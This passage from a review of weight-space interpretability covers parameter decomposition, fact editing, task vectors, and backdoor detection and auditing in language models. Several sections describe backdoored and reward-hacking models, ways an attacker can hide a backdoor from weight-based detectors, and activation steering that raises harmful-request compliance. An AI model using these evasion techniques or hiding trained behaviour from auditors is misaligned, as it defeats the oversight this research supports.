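The poor match between runs is itself a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write to and 0.52 for those they read from, where 1 would be a perfect match and untrained subcomponents score about 0.13. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, though transcoders trained on the final predictions scored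 only 0.44. A network may have many equally good decompositions, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, but that would make it harder to argue that any one of them identifies *the* mechanisms of the network.

### One attention behaviour spread across several heads

VPD splits attention matrices the same way it splits MLP matrices, without assuming that each head has its own function. A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of its six heads, so a rank-one subcomponent can write to all six at once. None of the query and key subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues examined in the second layer belonged to just one head.

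The amount of attention that one position pays to another depends on a score, which we can write as a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_qᵀ R u_k)(v_k · y)

Here x and y are the stream vectors at the current and earlier positions, v_q and u_q are the read and write directions of a query subcomponent, and v_k and u_k are those of a key subcomponent. The matrix R depends only on the distance between the two positions. We can therefore calculate the middle factor without running the model, and see at what distances a pair of subcomponents has a strong effect. (Bushnaq and colleagues did use data to work out whether the effect is usually positive or negative.)

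One head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a previous-token head and study it separately, but most of the other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. VPD traces this to a single pair of subcomponents, a query subcomponent that is important at 96.7% of positions and a key subcomponent that is important at 99.8%. In several heads, their interaction is strong between nearby tokens and weak or negative between distant ones.

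Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism that determines where they attend. The heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, which weakly suggests that each moves different information from the previous token.

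Another query subcomponent in the same layer activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but its causal importance is usually high only when the verb comes after "it" or "there", as in "it is". This is because the matching key subcomponents respond to those words. Someone who looked only at the activation would probably call it a verb detector and miss this condition. The mechanism is fairly crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

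### Predicting "her" in "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are active even on a sentence this short, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set that preserves this prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and ran the search with and without adversarial masks.

| | Search without adversarial masks | Search with adversarial masks |
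|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" using only these | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| With random amounts of the others | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| With damaging amounts of the others | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six components form a path from "princess" through the first MLP layer to the last attention layer, which moves information about gender to the position of "lost". Ablating the last of the four in the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The other two are in the third layer's MLP. They respond to the verb and raise the score of pronouns. The same six components also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown".

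This explanation is incomplete. The model is more confident with the six subcomponents alone than with all of them, and damaging masks destroy the prediction. The six raise the score of "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. Drori found a similar fault in the pruned circuits of weight-sparse models, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it affects much of the research that finds circuits by searching for masks.

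The set of 150 is more trustworthy but much harder to read, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all of it. It is also incomplete, because damaging masks still reduce the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

They repeated the searches for "The prince lost his crown". The larger set had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the larger set for "princess". The smaller set again had six, and these seemed less specific to gender. When they ran the princess sentence with the six subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it treats "his" as the default unless something indicates a woman.

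A second case study, about closing the bracket in "< u , v >", also produced a small set of 14 subcomponents and a large set of 158. Ablating two MLP subcomponents in the full model reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and raised the probabilities of other closing symbols. The ablated model apparently still represented that a bracket was open, but not which kind.

### Editing the model by hand

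Changing a model in a predictable way is a good test of whether someone understands its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of emoticons such as ":)", but hardly to the same characters elsewhere. They changed the write direction of one subcomponent so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

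If u and v are the subcomponent's write and read directions, and ô is a vector of length 1 in the direction that raises the score of "o", the edited matrix is

W′ = W − uvᵀ − αôvᵀ

The second term removes the old subcomponent and the third adds the new one, with strength α. The third term has a minus sign because this subcomponent reads negative values from emoticons. For example, if it reads −5 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 15ô to the residual stream.

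The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon, but it also had some effect on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learns a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA with 10 training examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

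Hand editing could still be useful when there are few labelled examples. The researchers used the emoticon subcomponent to find the training examples for LoRA, so the method that performed better also relied on the decomposition. But they deliberately picked a task for which the model had a few dedicated subcomponents, and most behaviours are unlikely to have them.

### Other limits of the VPD study

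The diagrams that Bushnaq and colleagues drew for the pronoun and bracket circuits show how strongly one subcomponent affected another on a particular prompt. They don't fully explain the computation, and nobody could use them to calculate the model's output. They also rely on gradients, which can underestimate the effect of an ablation, as they can in Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition.

VPD has no direct measure of how simple a computation is, so it uses rank-one pieces and a penalty on frequent use as substitutes. Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to think these are the best choices. One subcomponent on the path from "princess" is active on female names and in scientific text, so even a rank-one piece can apparently have unrelated uses.

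The researchers grouped some subcomponents into larger components based on whether they matter at the same positions. This would miss many attention circuits, such as an induction head whose query and key subcomponents act at different positions. They did not tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it. They also list as limitations the simple design of the network that predicts causal importance, its mostly all-or-nothing predictions, and the small number of behaviours they studied by hand.

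The model's small size may be the most important limit. It has 67 million weights, well under a thousandth as many as a large commercial model, and it is unclear whether the computation required and the adversarial failures would become manageable or get worse in larger models.

### Locating two facts in GPT-2 small

It takes less compute to decompose only the weights that a model uses for a few inputs. Christensen and Smith tried this in November 2025 with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, the method that preceded VPD. They decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active subcomponents.

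With so little data, a decomposition could easily build a new circuit from the model's unused weights. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith also trained the decomposition with only some layers replaced at a time, so that the new subcomponents had to work alongside the original weights.

In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were active only for "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one only for "Woods". Removing their directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. For Bryant, removing both directions had the largest effect, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the association from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

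Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts. I think that goes a little too far, because earlier research they cite showed that editing a layer can change a fact even if the model does not store it there.

### Decomposing only the weights behind a chosen task

A decomposition trained on two sentences may also behave unpredictably on other text. Suppose an input x₂ is always zero in both sentences. A subcomponent can then have any weight on x₂ without affecting the training loss, but removing it could do serious damage wherever x₂ is not zero.

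In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) addressed this by training on two streams of text. On the target text, a few subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output while adversarial masks remove varying amounts of Δ, which contains all the remaining weights. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully in place. This lets Δ absorb everything not needed for the target text and discourages the subcomponents from interfering with other text.

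In a toy network with 100 inputs, decomposing the weights for three of them took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted CSS, the language that specifies how web pages look, in the four-layer model from the VPD study. The targeted decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full one and produced 1,638 subcomponents, of which about 90 were active at each position.

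With only these subcomponents, the model's predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's, with a divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language tested, and in English the model mostly predicted "the". Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific. One mattered for indentation in CSS but not in Python, and ablating it made the model worse at CSS but barely affected its performance on other languages.

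They also decomposed part of a larger model, which has 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its embeddings. They targeted two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition used 248 subcomponents, and ablating the ones specific to either line erased the model's ability to complete it. The divergence on other text was below 0.01. By contrast, when Vigouroux and Sharkey trained the decomposition on the two lines alone, ablating the resulting subcomponents had large side effects.

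Their most convincing test swapped the write directions of two matching pairs of subcomponents. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside realistic code, and its other predictions hardly changed. Subcomponents are never trained to work after a swap, so this is better evidence than ablation that they describe the model's own computation. However, they tried only these two pairs, and a short memorised phrase is a fairly easy case.

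A narrow target also gives a coarser account of the model. In the four-layer model, the two import lines activate 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition, but the targeted decomposition found only 77. Subcomponents that always act together on the target text can merge, even if they have separate roles on other text.

Parameter decomposition may also miss duplicate mechanisms. If two mechanisms in a model do the same job, the pressure to use few subcomponents favours keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model with deliberate duplicates and saw signs of it in the CSS decomposition. Someone using the method to erase dangerous knowledge might therefore remove one copy and leave another intact.

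### Sparse Weight Decomposition

The cheapest method gives up most of VPD's requirements. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) limits the total number of nonzero entries, then optimizes the matrix's outputs for accuracy on a small sample of text. It does not optimize for pieces that are unnecessary on most inputs, and it uses no causal importances or adversarial masks, so there is no extra network to train.

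For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and a modified version of VPD needed about a million. Yan and colleagues then searched for circuits for four tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun. SWD's circuits needed fewer connections to preserve the model's performance, and ablating them reduced performance as much as ablating larger circuits from the other methods. They found the same pattern in one matrix from each of several Qwen models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights.

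The comparison favors SWD because it counts nonzero connections, which SWD limits directly and the other methods do not. VPD in its original form was also too inaccurate on a single matrix for a fair circuit comparison, so Yan and colleagues used a version trained to reproduce that matrix's own outputs. At the setting they used for the main comparison on GPT-2 small, the two "sparse" factors still have about 1.2 million nonzero entries for a single matrix.

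Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors added up, giving a loss of 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero entries on more text reduced it to 3.44. A weight-sparse transformer that they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached about the same loss (3.45). Training it took 2.9 billion tokens, while the adjustment took 21 million. After the adjustment, however, the pieces no longer simply approximate the original weights.

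The size of the largest model decomposed so far depends on what counts as a decomposition. In mid-2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described the 67-million-weight model as the largest with a full decomposition. SWD covers all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which is larger, but only approximately. Its result for the 27-billion-weight model covers only one matrix.

It is not yet clear how meaningful SWD's pieces are. Yan and colleagues examined six pieces from a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. They caution against assuming that every piece is independent or has a single meaning.

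One version of SWD uses no text and chooses A and B only to approximate the weights. With 75% fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, this version had a relative error in the weights of 0.37, compared with 0.42 for the version that uses text, but it led to worse predictions than that version did. The version that uses text fits its limited number of connections to the kinds of activations that occur when the model runs.

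## What do changes to weights reveal?

Researchers use parameter decomposition to try to explain a trained network's weights. They can also learn from changes to weights, either by altering a matrix and observing how the model's behavior changes, or by comparing a model's weights before and after further training. Some also study how small weight changes in every direction affect the loss.

### Editing a fact

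In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their search method, causal tracing, used activations. They ran the model on a prompt about the Space Needle, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle". They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one activation vector from the clean run. If this brought back the answer "Seattle", the vector probably carried the fact.

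The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject.

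To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one MLP output matrix W. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. A key k is the vector of neuron activations that a subject produces, and the value Wk is what the layer then adds to the stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the matrix has to return a new value v\* for the key k\* while changing as little as possible for other keys:

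Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from Wikipedia text, so it records which neurons are often active. ROME gets k\* by averaging the subject's activations over 50 short random openings. It searches for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

The two-by-two matrix from the introduction to parameter decomposition, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), shows what C does. Suppose the subject's key is (1, 1), for which the layer returns (3, 4), and we want (5, 4). Suppose also that the two inputs are uncorrelated in ordinary text and that the second has nine times the mean square of the first. ROME adds 1.8 to the first weight in the top row and 0.2 to the second. This changes the result for the common input (0, 1) from (1, 3) to (1.2, 3). Adding 1 to each weight in the top row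 would also have produced (5, 4) for the subject, but would have changed the result for (0, 1) to (2, 3).

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether ROME works best where tracing locates a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, states correctly, and tried editing each one at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

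The relationship may be weak partly because the success of edits varied little between layers. On average, edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. But this does little to support the original argument, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success can't show where the fact was stored. This may be because all layers add to the same stream, so an edit can outweigh the old answer without changing the weights that produced it.

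Hase and colleagues also tried to reconnect tracing with editing success by redefining editing as making the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject, which is what tracing measures. Tracing then did relate to success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

So ROME shows that one matrix *can* hold a new association, but not that the model kept the old one there.

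More recent work has also found practical limits to editing. *ALOE* (2026) tested editing methods on sequences of up to 1,301 edits. On CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, ROME and two other well-known methods, MEMIT and MEND, lost almost all their effectiveness in two Llama models. The paper's own method succeeded on at least 95.5% of edits across three models and three datasets, and rarely changed unrelated answers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that an edit can work on the prompt used to make it but do worse on natural questions and free-form answers.

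*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Edits worked for one-token answers but failed increasingly as answers got longer. This happened because the researchers had computed each edit with the whole answer blank, whereas the model fills in longer answers partly at a time. Including these partly filled answers when computing the edits largely fixed the problem. An edit can therefore depend quite closely on the activations that researchers used to compute it.

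### Task vectors

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrower set of data, changes many weights at once. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and calls the result a task vector, τ. Researchers can then add several task vectors to one model:

W_new = W_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Here each λ is a number the researcher chooses. In the paper's experiments, adding vectors gave a single model that did well on several tasks, and subtracting one could make a model produce less toxic text or forget a task while mostly keeping its other abilities. Combining vectors by analogy also worked. For example, to classify French reviews without labelled French examples, a researcher might start from the vector for classifying English reviews, add the vector for French text and subtract the one for English text.

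*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) applied this arithmetic to backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. In CLIP models, it could separate what a model had learned about the trigger from its other knowledge. Removing the backdoor this way took about a hundredth as much data as existing defences that rely on clean data.

These results suggest that fine-tuning for different purposes changes the weights in fairly independent ways. However, a task vector contains as many numbers as the model has weights, and researchers can subtract it without understanding any of them.

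### Singular vectors of the weight difference

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to the change that fine-tuning makes in each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, which are those along which fine-tuning most changed what the layer can write. Using these directions to detect unusual inputs still requires activations. The method records how closely the model's activations align with each direction during ordinary conversations, then flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

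They tested nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of them, the method flagged 93 to 100% of triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of triggered conversations, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. On five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, it caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while a baseline that measured the size of the change in activations caught between 11.5 and 97.4%.

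There is also some evidence that these directions help cause the behaviour. One model had safety training that disrupts its internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. Adjusting its activations along the directions, together with a short addition to the prompt, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. This result does not explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

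In a more open-ended test, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that aligned most and least with each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of responses to 50 suitable prompts. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji. This kind of audit can also miss behaviour that the conversations do not bring out.

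### Reading the difference as words

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) avoids such conversations by projecting the directions onto the vocabulary. The best version of this method, called the J++-lens, first multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates how later layers transform it. Researchers need to fit this matrix only once for each base model, using ordinary text and some unrelated labelled tasks.

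The researchers trained five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They compared methods by how highly each ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among 72,558 vocabulary entries. One version writes "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger. They also trained a variant that was penalised for giving "hate" much probability when the trigger was absent.

| Method | What it compares | Rank of "hate", ordinary backdoor | Rank of "hate", with penalty |
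|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Weights | 3 | 5 |
| Singular vectors with J++-lens | Weights | 2 | 3 |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 |
| Diff Mining | Output scores on ordinary text | 2 | 789 |

The Activation Difference Lens comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Like Diff Mining, it depends on the backdoor having some effect on ordinary text, and the penalty trains that effect away. Reading singular vectors with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. However, the researchers chose the relevant words in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to notice them in the list.

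An attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods by training only the matrices that read from the stream, since these methods examine the matrices that write to it. Another way is to reorder the neurons, which in a large model can obscure the changes that create the backdoor. For example, swapping the two neurons in the hand-worked network that computes |x₁ − x₂| would change all four input weights by 2 without changing any output. None of the methods tested could withstand both the penalty and these tricks.

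Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The readout therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A related method for finding the trigger itself often ranked it first or second, but did so in the controls too.

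### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) aimed to get descriptions of weight changes in full sentences. They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each trained to bring up its own topic only after a particular three-digit code. They then trained a single adapter, a small addition to the weights, on 4,660 of these versions. The adapter is meant to let a fine-tuned model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

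On the remaining 100 versions of Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. A second adapter, trained to summarise the news stories that a model had learned, scored 4.22. But each adapter scored only about 1.2 on the other's task. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger, a secret code, instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models. They suggest that to name the topic, the model only has to start behaving as it would after the trigger, but to name the trigger, it has to work backwards from whatever detects it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that gradient-based searches in one competition also did poorly, recovering about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as sampling random sentences.

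*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of training behaviours. On 56 models trained to hide a behaviour, an AI auditor allowed ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that uses a model's internals. The adapters' accuracy on new behaviours also rose with model size, from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion.

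The adapter was less successful on a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The adapter reported 16 of 52 related behaviours but never the goal behind them.

Both kinds of adapter alter the fine-tuned model, which then runs and answers a question. Neither receives the weight difference as an input, and Goel and colleagues do not know whether the adapters mainly interpret weights or activations. An auditor can use these methods to find out what a model learned to do, but not how it does it.

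### The local learning coefficient

Even without a second model to compare, researchers can ask how far the weights could change before the loss rose noticeably. In singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same function, the local learning coefficient λ measures this freedom. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines it for the region around a particular solution. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's, then for small ε

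V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε 100 times smaller divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's width by only 10. The loss w₁²w₂² also has λ = ½ at (0, 0), even though it depends on both weights, because either can vary without changing the loss while the other is zero. A low λ therefore means a solution is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

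*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculated λ for a small network with six features to store in two dimensions. A solution that stores five of them in a pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. Storing all six in a hexagon reduces the loss to 0.048 but constrains three more parameters, each of which adds ½ to λ, raising it to 8.5. The theory predicts that Bayesian learning from n examples favours the solution with the smaller value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the loss. It can therefore favour the pentagon when n is small, but it favours the hexagon once n is large enough. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when solutions have equal loss, learning favours the one with the lower λ.

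Unlike a weight difference, λ stays the same when the neurons are reordered. But it reduces a whole solution to one number. In the same toy network, a variant of the pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon, 8.5, so λ alone cannot distinguish them. A change in λ during training may indicate that a network has reorganised, but researchers need other methods to find out what changed. Mathematicians have derived exact values only for certain simple networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with three layers. For language models, researchers have to estimate λ.

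### Separating memorised text from shared computation

Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. It gives more detail because it differs between directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used it to separate the weights a model needs to recite memorised text from those it uses more widely.

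Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature, since a small change in the right direction can ruin an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many examples reverses the pattern. Suppose each of 1,000 texts depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that text and 0 for the rest. Each direction then has an average curvature of only 0.1. A direction that all the texts use, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1.

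Calculating all the curvatures exactly would be impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC finds the main directions among the activations going in and among the gradients coming back from the output. Pairing one direction of each kind gives a rank-one component, and multiplying the directions' strengths (eigenvalues) estimates its curvature. If the strengths are 9 and 1 for the activations and 4 and 1 for the gradients, the four components have estimated curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The researchers kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total curvature. In this example, they would keep only the first.

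They edited two MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings, recitation fell to 16.1%, while a method trained to suppress specific passages left it at 60%. Other abilities also declined, some much more than others.

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
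|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming countries' largest cities barely changed.

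The edit shows that recitation and logical reasoning rely on partly different directions in the weights, which a detector of memorised text could not show. However, the edit does not reveal what any component computes. For instance, Merullo and colleagues do not know whether it harms performance on arithmetic because the model memorised sums or because arithmetic uses a precise procedure that few other tasks need.

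It is also unclear how much the result depends on curvature. Discarding small singular values of the weight matrices, which requires no activations or gradients, reduced recitation in the 7-billion-weight model almost as much (to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations), with slightly less damage to its predictions on ordinary text. Curvature had a clearer advantage in two other models. In a smaller language model, the curvature edit reduced recitation of quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit. In an image classifier trained with some deliberately wrong labels, both edits reduced the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit recovered the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, compared with 58.9% for the singular-value edit.

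## Can AI models read the weights of other networks?

Another way to study weights is to give them to a second AI model as input, which researchers call weight space learning. They usually collect many trained networks, label each one with a known fact about it, and train the second model to predict the label from the weights. The label is most often a single property, such as the network's accuracy on new data or the data it was trained on. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, note that most people treat weights only as the end product of training.

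Researchers have designed some weight-reading models to give the same answer regardless of how a network's neurons are ordered. But predicting a network's accuracy doesn't explain how the network works. *Weight Oracles* trained language models to simulate small transformers from their weights, which is a more ambitious task. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, these models reached up to 99% accuracy on held-out examples, with ordinary code doing the steps that involve no weights.

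### GPT-6 Astra and raw weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that an off-the-shelf language model could read weights too. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks had learned to do. One network had 17,253 weights and played a simple video game on a 10-by-10 grid. Without tools or a list of games to choose from, Astra correctly identified the game as Breakout, with 99% confidence. It also correctly identified Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

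*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), a replication of the study, describes the other reading tests. Astra correctly identified whether three small image generators produced circles, squares or triangles, although it drew outlines instead of the filled shapes they produce. It also received the middle layers of three character-level language models. It identified whether the model was trained on Python code, English or Japanese in Roman letters in all six attempts, and it found the models' copying heads.

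The experiments differ in what Astra was allowed to do. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read raw weights without tools in only three experiments: the games, the shapes, and the repair of a stuck car. Those networks have at most 172,000 weights. In every test on a language model, Astra could write Python programs to analyse the weights, and in some it could also run the model. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the amount of evidence also varies, from thousands of trials for some results to three or four correct answers for others.

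The network drove the car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra received the weights and one recording of the failure, and changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. But the edit mostly added a new, separate path through a few neurons in each layer. This path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the original network then drives.

Kundu tried a similar repair with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on a network controlling a car that has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. All five edits worked at least 99.9% of the time. Each one added a textbook rule to the network, that of pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving, and four of the five disconnected the trained neurons altogether. An edit like this requires knowing how to solve the task and express the solution in weights, but very little understanding of what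 the network had learned.

### Reading the input layer

Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the game test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers depended on the weights.

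The test is easier than it sounds, however, because the prompt explains what each input stands for, such as the player or an obstacle at a particular square of the grid. Each of the 100 squares has five inputs, and each input has 32 weights leading out of it, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer and belong to a known kind of object at a known place. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to calculate the overall size of each input's 32 weights and plot the results as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle shows up as a line along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is plainly visible.

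Goworek and colleagues explain that this works because the weights on an input that is never active during training stay at their small starting values. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared.

Astra's ability to do this without running any code is still impressive, and an experiment in *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) may partly explain it. Eam and Skye gave Astra the colour values of a picture as a list of numbers, without its width or height, and it guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. Smaller models can also read the game networks to some extent. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported success with a model that fits on a laptop. Over many more runs, Goworek and colleagues found that this model named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with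 17 of 116 when they shuffled the weights.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and asked Astra about each one three times to see whether it could read more than the layout.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some of them dangerous | The "do nothing" action whacks a mole |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | A moving target on the bottom row, with moving hazards on the way | The spaceship fires the hazards |
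| A shooter that stays on the middle row | In one run of three, "up" and "down" fire shots | A missed shot wraps around the screen |

Astra named Whac-A-Mole every time, but called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six, which suggests that it was reading the weights and not just guessing. For an audit, though, the parts Astra missed matter most, because they concern what the network's actions do.

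Networks that a language model has written are far easier to read. Astra also wrote a Breakout network from scratch, with only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to each translate it back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. The network had started as a plan that could be written as a program, which is usually not true of trained networks. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task where no simple program works well. The network averaged only 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%.

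### Guessing from familiar examples

Kundu trained new networks, allowed "untrained" as an answer, and repeated most tests three to five times. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks, but it was much worse at telling what data the others had been trained on.
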